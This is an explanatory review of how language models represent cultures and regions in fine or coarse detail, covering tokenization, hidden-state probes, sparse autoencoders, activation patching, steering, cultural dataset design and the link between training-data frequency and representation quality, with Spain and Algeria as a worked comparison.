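# Which Cultures and Regions Language Models Represent in Fine Detail

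## What a fine-grained concept is inside a language model

A large language model is a neural network that learns to predict how a passage continues by training on a very large body of text. Much of that text describes places and peoples, including where cities are, what their inhabitants eat and how hosts receive guests. The network retains traces of this information, in far more detail for some places than for others. *Cultural Awareness is Represented but Not Decoded* (Chelombitko, Chelombitko and Hämäläinen, 2026) reports that 18 open models, when asked to name gods, reliably produced Zeus and Thor but often failed to produce their Finnish, Egyptian or Chinese counterparts.

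Researchers who study this unevenness look at a model's internal states as well as its answers, because a model can answer correctly by luck and its mistakes can have several causes. They are mainly concerned with under-represented cultures, which have little training text about them or by their members relative to their population.

### From a place name to a hidden state

Before a language model processes a name such as "Surabaya", Indonesia's second-largest city, a separate program called the tokenizer cuts the text into tokens, which are whole words or fragments of words. *How Long Is a Piece of String?* (Roberts, Han and Albanie, 2026) describes the usual procedure, which keeps merging neighbouring pieces that often occur together until the vocabulary is full. This keeps common words whole and splits rare ones into pieces. "Surabaya" might become "Sur", "ab" and "aya", and another model's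 tokenizer might split it differently. Even "Colosseum" takes four tokens in Llama-3.1-70B, according to *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026).

The network turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers, each of which revises them. The list for one token at one layer is called a hidden state. Llama-2-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), has 32 layers, and each of its hidden states holds 4,096 numbers. A layer can bring information into a token's state from earlier tokens but never from later ones. The state at "Sur" therefore cannot reflect what follows, and the state at "aya" is the first that can reflect the whole name. This is why researchers often read a place from the last token of its name. After the final layer, a step called the readout converts the hidden state into a score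 for every token in the vocabulary, and the next token of the answer comes from those scores.

A language model has to join the pieces of a name, and this can fail. In *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, Busigin and Pinter (2026) traced the process in Llama-2-7B, where the second layer carries a weak signal from the earlier fragments to the last one and combines the two there. Across twelve models, the joining took up the first 6 to 30% of the layers. When they split "advanced" into "advance" and "d", the model continued with "raft" and "iet", as though the "d" began a new word. *From Tokens to Words* (2024) reports that 23% of multi-token words never became readable at their last token in the open-weight models it covers. Models probably have the same difficulty with rare place names, although Busigin and Pinter studied only English words that also exist as single tokens.

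Once the model has assembled the whole name, the name's hidden state can carry information about the place. Some of this information takes the form of features. A feature is a direction in the hidden state, meaning a fixed pattern of increases and decreases across its 4,096 numbers, that stands for one concept. The further a state lies along the direction for Indonesia, the more strongly that concept is present. Single numbers rarely match single concepts because a model represents more concepts than it has numbers, which is called superposition. The state for Surabaya might combine features for Indonesia, Java and ports, or it might combine only "Asia" and "city". *Steering LLMs for Culturally Localized Generation* (2026) identifies features of this coarser kind in a Gemma model with 9 billion parameters. China, Japan, South Korea and Thailand share these features, and automated labelling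 describes one of them as Chinese geographical locations.

### Three tests of granularity

Granularity is how many distinctions a model's internal states capture within a place or culture, and how reliably those states distinguish it from its neighbours. A test of separation is whether the states for Surabaya, in Indonesia, differ from those for Kuala Lumpur or Manila. A test of inner detail is whether the states for Surabaya differ from those for Medan, also in Indonesia but on Sumatra, in ways that match the differences between the two cities. A test of use is whether such differences change the model's answers.

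A model can pass one of these and fail another. Suppose its states for Surabaya, Medan and Makassar all lie far along an Indonesia feature and are otherwise identical. It will name the right country for each city and won't confuse any of them with Kuala Lumpur, but it can only guess which of the three is on Java.

Llama-2-7B's hidden states separate countries well but contain little detail about where places lie within them. Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, trained a simple probe to predict the coordinates of thousands of places from these hidden states. The predictions accounted for 88% of the variation in latitude and longitude. A predictor that knew only each place's country, and put every place at that country's average position, would account for 96 to 97%. Within countries, the correlation between predicted and true values was 0.35 for latitude and 0.23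 for longitude, where zero means no ordering.

The 18 models that Chelombitko and colleagues tested, with 1.2 to 34 billion parameters, separated mythological names well internally but used that information poorly. A probe correctly identified which of ten mythological traditions a name belonged to in 61 to 88% of cases, against about 60% from spelling alone. When asked for the name itself, the models gave the right one in only 9 to 43% of cases. This comparison is somewhat unfair to the models, because the probe worked on a sentence that already contained the name, while the models had to produce it. When given ten names to choose from, they picked correctly 67% of the time on average, which still leaves a large gap.

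The same caution applies to correct answers. In *The Culture Within*, Arif, Danisman and colleagues (2026) wrote 9,261 everyday scenarios from the documented customs of 75 countries and tested Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen-3.5-27B on them. With no country named, the models chose the locally documented behaviour from two options 70 to 78% of the time. Many customs are widespread or easy to guess, so a test of use has to check whether the answer changes in the right direction when the prompt names a place with different customs instead of Surabaya.

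### Four methods and their limits

A probe is a simple model that researchers train to read a property, such as latitude, from hidden states. They train it on some places with known latitudes and test it on others. Success shows that the information is available in the state, but not that the model uses it, a distinction that *What do your logits know?* (2026) stresses. Success also doesn't prove that the model has built anything like a map. Barenholtz recovered about half of the variation in coordinates from static word vectors, which record only which words appear near each other in text. Failure is also inconclusive, because a probe can miss information that is present. After Barenholtz removed country membership from Llama-2-7B's states, a new probe ordered places within countries noticeably better than the original had, with correlations of 0.55 and 0.53.

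A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network that rewrites a hidden state as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary. It learns thousands of features without the researcher choosing the concepts in advance. A person or, often, another language model then infers what each feature stands for from the texts that activate it. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that this makes the method good at finding concepts nobody thought to look for, but they report that it has done worse than simple probes on concepts researchers can name beforehand. The rewriting also loses information, so the model may have a concept of Surabaya even if the dictionary has no feature for it.

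Activation patching copies a hidden state from one run of a model into another to see what changes. Lincroft and colleagues illustrate it with an open-weight model that completes "The Colosseum is in the city of" with "Rome". When they copied in a single state from a matching prompt about the Eiffel Tower, taken at layer 20 over the word "Tower", the model answered "Paris". That state was enough to change the answer, but the patch does not show how the change happened. A single pair of prompts may also be unusual, so researchers normally repeat the procedure over many pairs and layers. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) is a guide to reading such results. Patches that copy only a chosen direction and leave the rest of the state alone can mislead. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) explains how they can alter the output even if the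 model does not normally rely on that direction.

Steering adds a chosen direction to the hidden state to push the output towards a concept. In the best-known case, Anthropic researchers found a direction for the Golden Gate Bridge and used it to make a chatbot that mentioned the bridge in all its replies. Steering shows that a direction can produce an effect, but not that the model uses the direction without steering or that the output is accurate. If a push towards Indonesia fills an answer with batik and gamelan music, the direction is evidently related to Indonesia, but the model may still not distinguish the cities of Surabaya and Medan.

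### Readable information and used information

Much of the research in this field starts from a probe, and its most common mistake is to assume that the model relies on whatever the probe can read. A probe can read information that the model doesn't use in its output, because the probe and the model's readout use different directions in the hidden state. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) documents this during the training of Pythia-6.9B, whose hidden states separated singular from plural subjects before the model's output did. Similarly, a hidden state could encode the fact that Surabaya is on Java along a direction that the readout doesn't use.

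Altering a model's hidden states can show whether it uses the information in them. In *More than Correlation*, Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023) trained probes to read coordinates from the hidden states of city names in two small models, DeBERTa-v2 and GPT-Neo. They then altered those states to make the coordinates more or less accurate, and the models' predictions of each city's country improved or worsened accordingly. This is good evidence that location information plays a part in those two models' answers, but it doesn't extend to other models, or to customs and food.

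*Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) cites evidence of the opposite mismatch, from work by Nadaf on three model families of 7 to 9 billion parameters. In 5 of 72 combinations of task and model, adding a direction to the hidden state steered the output even though a probe and two other decoding methods had all failed to find the answer there.

### Three faults that look alike from outside

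In one scenario from Arif and colleagues, a guest at a birthday party in Indonesia hands the host a wrapped present. The documented custom is for the host to set it aside and open it later. Suppose a model advises the host to open it right away.

The knowledge may be absent because the training text included too little about Indonesian presents. The answer then probably follows the model's default culture, which is the culture its answers fit when the prompt doesn't name one. The default was Anglophone in all three models that Arif and colleagues tested.

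A model may instead hold the knowledge but fail to express it. *Inside-Out* (2025) describes an extreme form of this in open-weight models, where a model ranked the correct answer to a question above every wrong candidate but never produced it in 1,000 attempts. Larger models have this problem too. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) estimated that GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95 to 98% of 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, but could not recall 25 to 33% of the facts without reasoning first. These models may well have stored a smaller share of local customs, since Wikipedia is a favourable source.

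The prompt can also override the answer a model would otherwise give. Arif and colleagues added a false claim to each scenario, such as that Indonesians open gifts immediately. On questions each model had answered correctly from the country's name alone, Llama-3.1-8B was still right only 25.5% of the time, and Gemma-3-12B 17.6%. Blocking the path inside the network through which the false claim affected the answer raised these figures to 88.9% and 85.7%. On questions the models had originally answered incorrectly, they were right only 13.9% and 25.8% of the time with the same block, so it mainly restored knowledge they already had.

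An accuracy score counts all three cases as the same error, but their remedies have little in common. More text about Indonesia may help a model that never learned the custom, though it will not train a model to reject a false claim in its prompt.

### Why most internal evidence comes from open models

Probes, autoencoders, patching and steering all require access to a model's hidden states. Developers of open-weight models publish the parameters, so anyone with suitable hardware can run these models, record their states and change them. The leading commercial models run on their developers' own computers and usually return only text. Anthropic could steer its own chatbot towards the Golden Gate Bridge, but an outside researcher could not have. Hardware also limits which models researchers can study. Chelombitko and colleagues used only models of at most 35 billion parameters, the most they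 could fit on four graphics processors.

Outsiders can still learn about closed models by asking well-designed questions. Calderon and colleagues tested whether GPT-5 had stored a fact by having it continue the Wikipedia passage leading up to that fact, then comparing the result with its answers to plain questions. This can distinguish facts the model lacks from facts it fails to recall without access to its hidden states, at least when the source text is known. Questions cannot replace the experiment with the blocked claim in the same way. Arif and colleagues acknowledge that larger or proprietary models may resist false claims about a culture more often than the three they studied. Outsiders can measure how often that happens, but they cannot trace the cause inside the model.

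## Choosing which cultures to compare, and at what scale

All four methods need a list of places or peoples to compare, which researchers must draw up before they look inside a model. The labels on the list limit what they can find. If every sentence about Java and Sumatra is labeled "Indonesia", a probe trained on those labels cannot show whether the model distinguishes the two islands.

Most researchers choose countries or languages. *Towards Measuring and Modeling "Culture" in LLMs* (Adilazuarda, Mukherjee et al., 2024) surveyed more than 90 papers and found none that explicitly defined culture. The papers instead used proxies, or measurable stand-ins, for culture. Demographic proxies specify who belongs to a culture, such as everyone living in Indonesia, while semantic proxies specify which part of life represents it, such as food or etiquette. Region served as a demographic proxy in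 37 papers, language in 35, and the two together in 17.

### Many cultures in one country

In *Common to Whom?*, Madhusudan, More and colleagues (2026) tested how much of everyday life is shared across India. They asked five people from each of five regions 611 questions about matters such as gifts, clothing and festivals, and recorded an answer for a region when at least four of its five people agreed. All five regions had an answer to 132 questions, and the answers matched on only 52 of them, or 39.4%. Asked about games at harvest festivals, South Indians named jallikattu, in which men try to hold on to a running bull, while Central Indians named kite flying.

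The exact percentage is not very reliable, because five people recruited online are too few to represent South India well and the researchers counted "silk" and "silk and cotton" as different answers. Still, the regions agreed most about traffic and least about festivals, as one would expect if the differences were real.

A country label can also hide a model's tendency to default to certain regional cultures within that country. Madhusudan and colleagues gave eight models, including Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-5.2, 79 multiple-choice questions. The options were answers from different Indian regions, with the regions' names removed. All eight models chose Central and North Indian answers more often than chance, and most chose West and East Indian ones less often. Such a model could still get full marks on a test that accepts only one "Indian" answer.

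Smaller units also group different cultures together. "South India" combines Tamil Nadu, Kerala and several other states with their own languages and cuisines. Participants from East India agreed on only 53.6% of the 515 questions in the final dataset. People within every region also differ by religion, caste and whether they live in a town or a village.

### Peoples divided by borders

The Hani of southern China and the Akha of Thailand are one people under two names. A study organised by country would test how well a model describes the Hani in China and perhaps the Akha in Thailand, but not whether it identifies them as the same people.

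In *Knowing Is Not Telling*, Sun, Chen and Jiang (2026) asked GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2 about nine communities that span China's border with Southeast Asia. They posed yes-or-no questions about cross-border ties and separately requested open-ended accounts of the same matters. The accounts reduced the community to a minority of a single state in 10.1% of GPT-5.1's English answers and 62.6% of DeepSeek-V3.2's Chinese answers. Their treatment of cross-border identity scored about the same whether the model had answered the matching yes-or-no question correctly (8.50 out of 12) or not (8.35).

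Sun and colleagues conclude that missing knowledge is not the main cause. Their evidence is suggestive at best, since a model can often guess the answer to a yes-or-no question. The high rate in Chinese may also be partly specific to China, which officially classifies its population into 56 ethnic groups. All nine communities fall under one of them, so a model writing in Chinese has that category readily available. Results might differ for Kurds or Sami.

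### Languages and the people who use them

Language is a convenient label for culture because researchers can sort text by it automatically. But Spanish and Arabic are each the language of many countries, and *INCLUDE-2.0* (2026) points out that the language of a question about voting ages or speed limits does not determine the answer. Whether Arabic speakers share a culture is itself disputed. *LLM Alignment for the Arabs* (2025) contrasts the nationalist idea of one Arab culture with local identities traced to ancient Egyptians, Assyrians or Amazighs, and treats both as extremes. *CrossCult-KIBench* (2026) divides its data by language but warns that speakers of one language need not share a single norm.

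Researchers who label cultures by language can also confuse a model's poor command of a language with poor knowledge of its speakers. Uzor, Lemofouet and Anyanwu (2026), in *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?*, tested models on the culture of the Igbo, a people of south-eastern Nigeria. Most of the models lacked the knowledge even when the questions were in English, and switching to Igbo mainly made their language worse.

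Researchers can avoid this confusion by comparing populations that write in the same language. Dunn, Adams and Tayyar Madabushi (2024) did this for 130 countries in *Pre-Trained Language Models Represent Some Geographic Populations Better Than Others*. They gathered English-language tweets from within 25 kilometres of more than 900 airports and sorted them into about 86,000 samples. Each sample had one tweet for each of the same 250 common words, such as "money", "school" and "family". Because the samples shared a language, a medium and roughly similar topics, differences between them should mostly reflect who wrote them.

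They then measured each sample's perplexity, which is the exponential of the average negative log-probability a model assigns to each token. Low perplexity means the model predicts the text well. They tested six models from the OPT and BLOOM families, with 350 million to 3 billion parameters. On a scale where zero is the average over all samples and one unit is a standard deviation, OPT-2.7B's perplexity was −1.17 for the United States, −0.84 for the United Kingdom, 1.06 for India and 1.38 for Malaysia. A country's native language did not fully explain the differences, since BLOOM-3B predicted English tweets from Spain better than those from Australia. National wealth and population size did not explain them either.

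How well these models fit English tweets also varied widely within some countries. The standard deviation between places was 0.19 in the United Kingdom, 1.29 in India and 1.96 in Indonesia. Some of Indonesia's spread may be noise, because Southeast Asian places had about half as many samples each as Western European ones. Even so, Indonesia's average is a poor guide to how well the models fit tweets from any one of its cities.

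Both model families date from 2022, so these figures are out of date. They are also based on tweets in English, whose writers are not typical Indonesians. Perplexity can rise because of unfamiliar grammar as well as unfamiliar place names. Researchers could still apply the design to any model that provides token probabilities.

### The objection to labels and trivia

Zhou, Bamman and Bleaman (2025) surveyed 57 papers for *Culture is Not Trivia* and found that 36% used nationality as a proxy for culture and 40% acknowledged covering too few cultures. They argue that drawing better boundaries would not be enough, because people create and contest culture as they deal with one another, and a list of facts cannot capture that. A statement such as "Midwesterners call fizzy drinks 'pop'" records what people say about Midwesterners, so a dataset of such statements gathered from the internet consists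 mainly of their writers' stereotypes.

*Hire Your Anthropologist! Rethinking Culture Benchmarks Through an Anthropological Lens* (AlKhamissi, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) criticizes several of the 20 cultural datasets it examines for treating nations as natural cultural units, although states are political creations with histories of migration and conquest. One dataset, SeaExam, puts Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand under a single label.

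The objection also matters for work on hidden states. A model might have dozens of distinct features for Egypt, all learned from text written by tourists. Its representation of Egypt would then be fine-grained, but Egyptians would not recognise it.

None of these critics proposes to stop measuring. Adilazuarda and colleagues consider proxies sensible if researchers state which one they used. AlKhamissi and colleagues would keep the nation as one layer among several. Zhou and colleagues suggest localization, which means starting from a particular product and its users. They note that differences in medical literacy may matter more than nationality for a medical chatbot.

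Country labels are good enough for many purposes, including questions about law and public institutions and tests of whether a model separates Indonesia from Malaysia. Studying how a model represents differences within a country requires labels for groups or regions inside it. A probe that succeeds on country labels shows that the model distinguishes texts about different countries, but not that it understands how people there live.

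### How selection removes the cultures at issue

Even with a sensible unit, researchers often drop the places they most need to study. The Google DeepMind study *Steering LLMs for Culturally Localized Generation* began with CANDLE, a collection of statements about culture extracted from web pages, which covers more than 240 countries and regions. The researchers kept only those with at least 500 statements, which left 22. These include the United Kingdom as well as England and Scotland, which are parts of it. Egypt is the only African country, and sub-Saharan Africa, South America and Indonesia are missing altogether.

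The threshold had a purpose, since many of the statements were repetitive or trivial ("Canadian whisky is made in Canada"). But the researchers then sampled only 100 statements per country and had GPT-4.1 write another 100, so a lower threshold might have admitted more countries with only some added repetition. The threshold excludes countries with little text, and a shortage of text is probably what causes coarse representation. Differences among the 22 are therefore likely to understate differences across all 240.

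Other datasets have different gaps. *Do You Know About My Nation?* (2025) tests factual knowledge of subjects such as monuments and leaders, and reports results for nine countries, none of them African. *Cultural Authenticity* (2026) draws on a survey of 5,629 people in 13 countries, including Cameroon and Nigeria. In *BLEND*, Myung, Lee and colleagues (2024) asked people in 16 countries and regions the same 500 questions about daily life.

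| Source | Places compared | African places | Spain | Algeria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Steering LLMs for Culturally Localized Generation* | 22 | Egypt | Yes | No |
| *Do You Know About My Nation?* | 9 | None | Yes | No |
| *Cultural Authenticity* | 13 | Cameroon, Nigeria | No | No |
| Myung and colleagues | 16 | Algeria, Ethiopia, Northern Nigeria | Yes | Yes |

Datasets that cover many cultures tend to rely on descriptions from outside those cultures. CultureAtlas, for example, spans 193 countries but comes mostly from English Wikipedia. It also sorts cultural groups into high-, medium- and low-resource, with Spain in the high group and Laos in the low one. *CALM* (2026) explains that this sorting depends on socioeconomic development as well as the amount of text available. If a model does worse on the low-resource group, we therefore can't tell from the categories alone whether scarce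 text is the cause.

Asking local people gives better material but takes more effort. Myung and colleagues found most of their annotators through an online recruitment platform, but had to recruit people directly for eight places, including Algeria, Ethiopia and Assam.

### Datasets below the level of the country

Since 2025, researchers have published several datasets that allow finer comparisons. India has the most detailed coverage. *SANSKRITI* (2025) contains 21,853 questions on all 28 states and 8 union territories, and *DIWALI* (2025) lists dances, textiles, festivals and other items for the same 36 units. *SaudiCulture* (2025) covers Saudi regions, and the earlier *IndoCulture* (2024) covers eleven Indonesian provinces.

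*CARTE* (Almeida Carneiro, Xypolopoulos and colleagues, 2026) is the clearest test of whether a model distinguishes neighbouring regions. It has 3,132 multiple-choice questions covering France's 13 metropolitan regions, which include Corsica but not the overseas regions. The screening gave a question the top mark for regional specificity only if replacing the region's name with another's would change the answer. The researchers tested 32 open-weight models with 1 to 30 billion parameters, and the best answered about three-quarters of the questions correctly. Accuracy differed by twelve points between the best-known and least-known regions. Gemini 3.8 Flash reached about 95%, though an earlier Gemini model had written the questions, which may have helped.

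If gaps this large exist within France, one of the best-documented countries in the world, they may well be larger elsewhere. But administrative regions are proxies for cultures too. France drew its present regions in 2016, and one of them, Grand Est, combines Alsace, which has Germanic dialects, with Champagne.

A dataset can instead cover a single people. Uzor and colleagues built one from Igbo sources and had native speakers verify it. They caution that a model can pass multiple-choice questions by matching patterns, so finer cultural labels alone do not make a better test.

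### Spain and Algeria

Spain and Algeria make a useful pair for comparing these methods. Each has close to 50 million people, so population cannot explain much of any difference in how models represent them. The supply of text is very unequal, though, and only Spain passed the 500-statement threshold in CANDLE. Both countries are in the dataset by Myung and colleagues, which has the same questions for each country in English and in a local language, Spanish or Arabic.

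Spain and Algeria differ in ways that complicate the comparison. Spain is richer. Much of the world's Spanish text comes from Latin America and describes life there, while Algerians write in French as well as Arabic, and their everyday spoken Arabic differs considerably from the written standard. The amount of Spanish or Arabic text is therefore a poor measure of a model's exposure to either country. Both countries also vary internally. Spain includes the Basque Country, which has its own dataset, BertaQA (2024), and Algeria has a large Amazigh population.

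Researchers can separate the effect of language from the effect of place. *INCLUDE-2.0* recommends control questions whose answers are the same everywhere. If a model does worse on these in Arabic than in Spanish, some of its difficulty with Arabic questions about Algeria probably comes from the language. Asking about Algeria and a Spanish-speaking country in English removes the difference in language, but it favours whichever country English-language writers have described more.

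## Predicting coarse concepts from the training data

Researchers can predict which places a model will represent coarsely, before looking inside it, by comparing how much training text there is about different places, such as Spain and Algeria. The prediction is based on how a network fits many concepts into a limited list of numbers.

### Why rare concepts lose out

A hidden state in Llama-2-7B has 4,096 dimensions, so it has room for only 4,096 features if their directions must all be at right angles to each other. Web text describes far more towns, dishes and people than that. Superposition makes room for more features by using directions that are only nearly at right angles. This causes interference, where an active feature makes others with overlapping directions appear slightly active too.

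*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) studied this in networks small enough to analyse completely. Each network compresses a list of features x into a shorter list, h = Wx, and is trained to reconstruct x as ReLU(Wᵀh + b), where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. Each feature has an importance, which sets how heavily training penalises errors in reconstructing it.

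In the smallest case, the network has a single number to store two features, say Spain and Algeria. It can use the number for Spain alone and always predict the average for Algeria, or it can record Spain as a positive value and Algeria as a negative one. With the second option, it recovers the feature perfectly when a text is about only one country, but the two signals cancel when a text is about both.

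The better choice depends on how often that happens. Suppose each country appears independently in a share p of texts, with a strength anywhere between 0 and 1, and let r be Algeria's importance relative to Spain's. Leaving Algeria out gives an average error of r(p/3 − p²/4), and sharing the number gives (1 + r)p²/6. If each country appears in half of all texts, sharing gives the smaller error only when Algeria is more than two-thirds as important as Spain. If each appears in a tenth of texts, Algeria needs to be only about 6% as important. Elhage and colleagues found an abrupt switch of this kind both in theory and in trained networks.

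Another experiment trained a network to represent five features in two dimensions. When all five features were always present, the network stored the two most important and ignored the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four of them in opposed pairs and dropped the least important. When each was absent 90% of the time, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

Rarity therefore has two effects. A model can pack many concepts together because most of them are absent from most texts. But a concept that seldom appears also adds little to the total error, so omitting it when space is short raises the error only slightly. This second effect is an inference from the way training adds up errors, since a mistake that occurs in a tenth as many texts adds about a tenth as much to the total. These networks did not test it, because the features within each network were equally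 frequent and differed only in importance.

### How neighbours come to share a direction

The five-feature example explains why a model might have no concept of a small town, but not why it would treat the town as very similar to its neighbours. The features in the example occur independently, whereas the names of neighbouring towns tend to appear in the same texts.

*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) trained a similar network on real text. Each input recorded which of 10,000 common words appeared in a passage of Wikipedia. The network gave overlapping directions to words that often occurred together, and the interference between them was often helpful. For example, "December" raised the score for "Christmas", which is usually correct. Words grouped by meaning most clearly when the network had to compress each input into 200 numbers. The grouping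 weakened at 800 numbers but returned when the researchers added weight decay, a penalty on large weights that is also common in training language models.

"Beatles" was too rare to get a nearly separate direction, and the network could hardly reconstruct it from the word alone. The surrounding words improved the reconstruction in 81% of the test passages that contained the word.

If language models work in the same way, a rarely mentioned Algerian town would share much of its direction with "Algeria", "Sahara" and other words that appear near it. The model might then handle the town fairly well in a paragraph about Algeria but badly when a question gives only its name. This is a conjecture, because the network in the experiment ignores word order and is far simpler than a language model, but it is a reason to test rare names both alone and in context.

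Geographical structure can also arise without any such overlap. Prieto and colleagues trained another small network to predict the direction from one American city to another, using the 1,000 most populous cities. No pair appeared twice, so the network could not rely on cities occurring together. It still learned coordinates, and a probe trained on some of the cities accounted for 98% of the variation in the positions of the others. Keeping only the coordinate directions reduced the network's accuracy from 97.9% to 93.2%. Removing only those directions reduced it to 22.4%, about what guessing among four quadrants would give.

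The network learned precise positions because its task required them. Predicting ordinary text seldom requires such precision, which may be one reason Barenholtz found so little geographical order within countries in Llama-2-7B.

### Country names and national wealth

In *Richer Countries and Richer Representations*, Zhou, Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2022) looked for effects of frequency in BERT, an early Google model that fills in missing words. They estimated how often each country's name appeared in the Wikipedia text and books BERT was trained on, and counted how many tokens BERT split the name into.

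| Tokens in the name | Countries | Average mentions | Average GDP (US$ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 134 | 74,882 | 431 |
| 2 | 32 | 68,148 | 871 |
| 3 | 15 | 8,711 | 35 |
| 4 or more | 12 | 4,309 | 15 |

Frequency accounted for 38% of the variation in the number of tokens. The relationship would probably be stronger without names such as "United States", which takes two tokens because it is two words.

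Zhou and colleagues measured how distinctly BERT represents countries by averaging its last four layers for each single-token country name and computing the cosine similarity between countries, where 1 means the same direction. The least frequent tenth of names had an average similarity to one another of 0.610, compared with 0.582 for the most frequent tenth. Haiti had a similarity of at least 0.7 with 59 other countries, and France with 21. When the researchers blanked out country names in Wikipedia sentences, BERT correctly restored 26% of the rare names and 42% of the frequent ones.

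How often a country was mentioned accounted for only 8% of the variation in its average similarity to the others. Mentions correlated strongly with GDP (0.82), but GDP correlated only weakly with similarity (−0.28). Total GDP also depends on population, so neither correlation isolates the effect of wealth.

BERT is now mainly of historical interest, but later work has retested parts of the argument. *Whose Data, Whose Benchmark?* (2026) found that countries with a larger share of GDP tended to have a larger share of country mentions in all five image-text collections it examined. This supports the link between economic size and data, but it does not concern hidden states. Dunn and colleagues, by contrast, found that neither wealth nor population explained how well OPT and BLOOM models predicted tweets from different countries.

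*A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) mapped countries by how similar a model's outputs about them were across many tasks. African countries lay close together, as the BERT results suggest, but Western European countries formed one of the densest groups on the map. Similar outputs may only mean that a model treats countries alike, so this does not directly contradict the BERT results. None of these later studies repeats the BERT measurement on the hidden states of a current language model, so the claim that richer countries have more distinct concepts rests on old evidence.

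### How often the parts of a fact must meet

A place's name can appear thousands of times in lists of flights or hotels that give no information about the place. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (Merullo, Smith and colleagues, 2025) therefore counts how often the two parts of a fact, such as a country and its largest city, appear together.

They then tested whether the model represented the relation between a subject and its answer in a simple form. When a model completes a sentence about Algeria's largest city, the hidden state for "Algeria" passes through many layers before the model produces "Algiers". The researchers tested whether one linear formula, o ≈ Ws + b, could approximate that process, where s is the state for the country and o is the final state that produces the answer. They fitted W and b on eight examples per relation, then used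 the formula to edit one subject's state so that the model would give another subject's answer. The formula's causality score is the share of edits that worked.

Across 25 kinds of fact, the score was reliably above 0.9 once the pairs in a relation had appeared together often enough on average. The threshold was about 1,000 to 2,000 times for OLMo-7B and the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J, and about 4,000 times for the smaller OLMo-1B. In the OLMo models, for which the researchers had checkpoints, it did not matter whether a relation reached its threshold early or late in training. The score correlated more strongly with how often the pair appeared together (0.82) than with how often the subject appeared at all (0.66).

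Suppose Algerian towns appear with the names of their provinces 300 times each on average, and Spanish towns 5,000 times. OLMo-7B would then probably have a clean linear representation of the town-to-province relation for Spain but perhaps not for Algeria. However, the thresholds are averages over a whole relation, so they do not determine how the model represents any single town. Three models are also too few to establish how the threshold changes with model size. These figures do not apply to sparse autoencoders, whose dictionaries have their own frequency threshold.

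A model can also be used to estimate how often something appeared in its training data, which is useful when a developer publishes the model but not the data. Merullo and colleagues trained a predictor on OLMo-7B and used it to estimate how often the answers to factual questions occurred in GPT-J's training data. Its estimates were within a factor of ten of the true count 65% of the time, compared with 42% for a predictor that used only the model's accuracy and confidence, and 31% for always guessing the average. Individual estimates can be badly wrong. Princess Diana appeared 27,094 times, but the predictor estimated 5,826 when the question concerned Prince William and 131 when it concerned Prince Harry.

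### Names that are also ordinary words

The Arabic name for Algeria is also the name of its capital and means "the islands", so a search for the word finds all three uses. In *On The Origin of Cultural Biases in Language Models*, Naous and Xu (2025) found that names with several meanings are difficult for models to handle as well as for people to count.

Researchers gave models parallel Arabic and English passages and had them pick out the place, dish or person mentioned. In Arabic, Llama-3.3-70B correctly identified 95.6% of Western places and 80.7% of Arab ones. In English, it identified 99.9% and 98.6%. The places were the same in both languages, so a lack of information about Arab places cannot explain most of the gap in Arabic.

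The training data of these models is not public, so Naous and Xu estimated how often names occur in it from mC4, a large web corpus. Models did best on names that occurred between about 1,000 and 100,000 times. They did worse on very rare names and, especially in Arabic, on names that occurred more than a million times. Many of those very frequent names are also ordinary words. On frequent Arab place names with a second meaning, models of about 70 billion parameters barely reached 70% accuracy, while most models came close to 90% on names without a second meaning. Western names rarely have this problem in Arabic, because they are usually transliterations with no other meaning.

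The competing word can even belong to another language. In Arabic script, the Moroccan town of Ouazzane is spelled the same as the Farsi word for "weight", and accuracy fell as names became more common in other languages that use the script.

Tokenization made this worse. In BERT, a single token was a sign of a frequent, well-represented country, but in Arabic, models did worst on place names that formed a single token, particularly if the token was also an ordinary word. They did better on names split into several tokens. When a place and a word share a single token, the model starts with the same embedding for both, while an unusual sequence of tokens may help to tell them apart. Models with very large Arabic vocabularies, which turn more common words into single tokens, did especially poorly on such names.

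The task measures only whether a model recognises a name in a passage, not how much it has learned about the place. But a model that reads "Algeria" as "the islands" can't use whatever it has learned about Algeria.

### Which places web text covers

Many openly documented training corpora come from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. *FineWeb2* (2025) describes a multilingual corpus with 139 billion words of Italian and 60 billion of Indonesian, although Indonesia has nearly five times Italy's population. Such totals are useful for comparing countries only when each language is spoken mainly in one country.

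In *FineWeb-CLaR*, Al Ghussin, Gavaller and colleagues (2026) tried to assign each of the 30.9 billion documents in FineWeb and FineWeb2 to a country using its web address, which may end in ".dz" for Algeria or ".es" for Spain. They could label only 25.6% of the documents, and the amount of labeled text varied between parts of the world by a factor of more than 100. The largest combination of language and country was English in the United Kingdom, with 1.33 billion documents, while Chichewa in Malawi had 546.

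The United Kingdom probably ranks first because British sites often use ".uk", while most American ones use ".com", which isn't tied to a country. Even the labels with the highest confidence matched the region declared in a page's code only 41% of the time. The labels are therefore better for finding very large differences than for comparing, say, Spain with Italy.

Document counts can also overstate the variety of the text. In 34% of the language and country combinations that Al Ghussin and colleagues studied in detail, more than half the documents came from a single website. In a few, every document came from one site, typically a multilingual portal or a collection of machine-translated pages. If most Algerian documents came from one such site, their number would be a poor measure of how much a model could learn about Algeria.

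Counting only a sample of a corpus can make it seem to lack material that it contains. In an earlier version of the same analysis, which used a fiftieth of the English text, the corpus appeared to have too little evidence about the Caribbean on every cultural topic. The gap disappeared when the researchers used the full corpus, because most of the missing material was on English pages.

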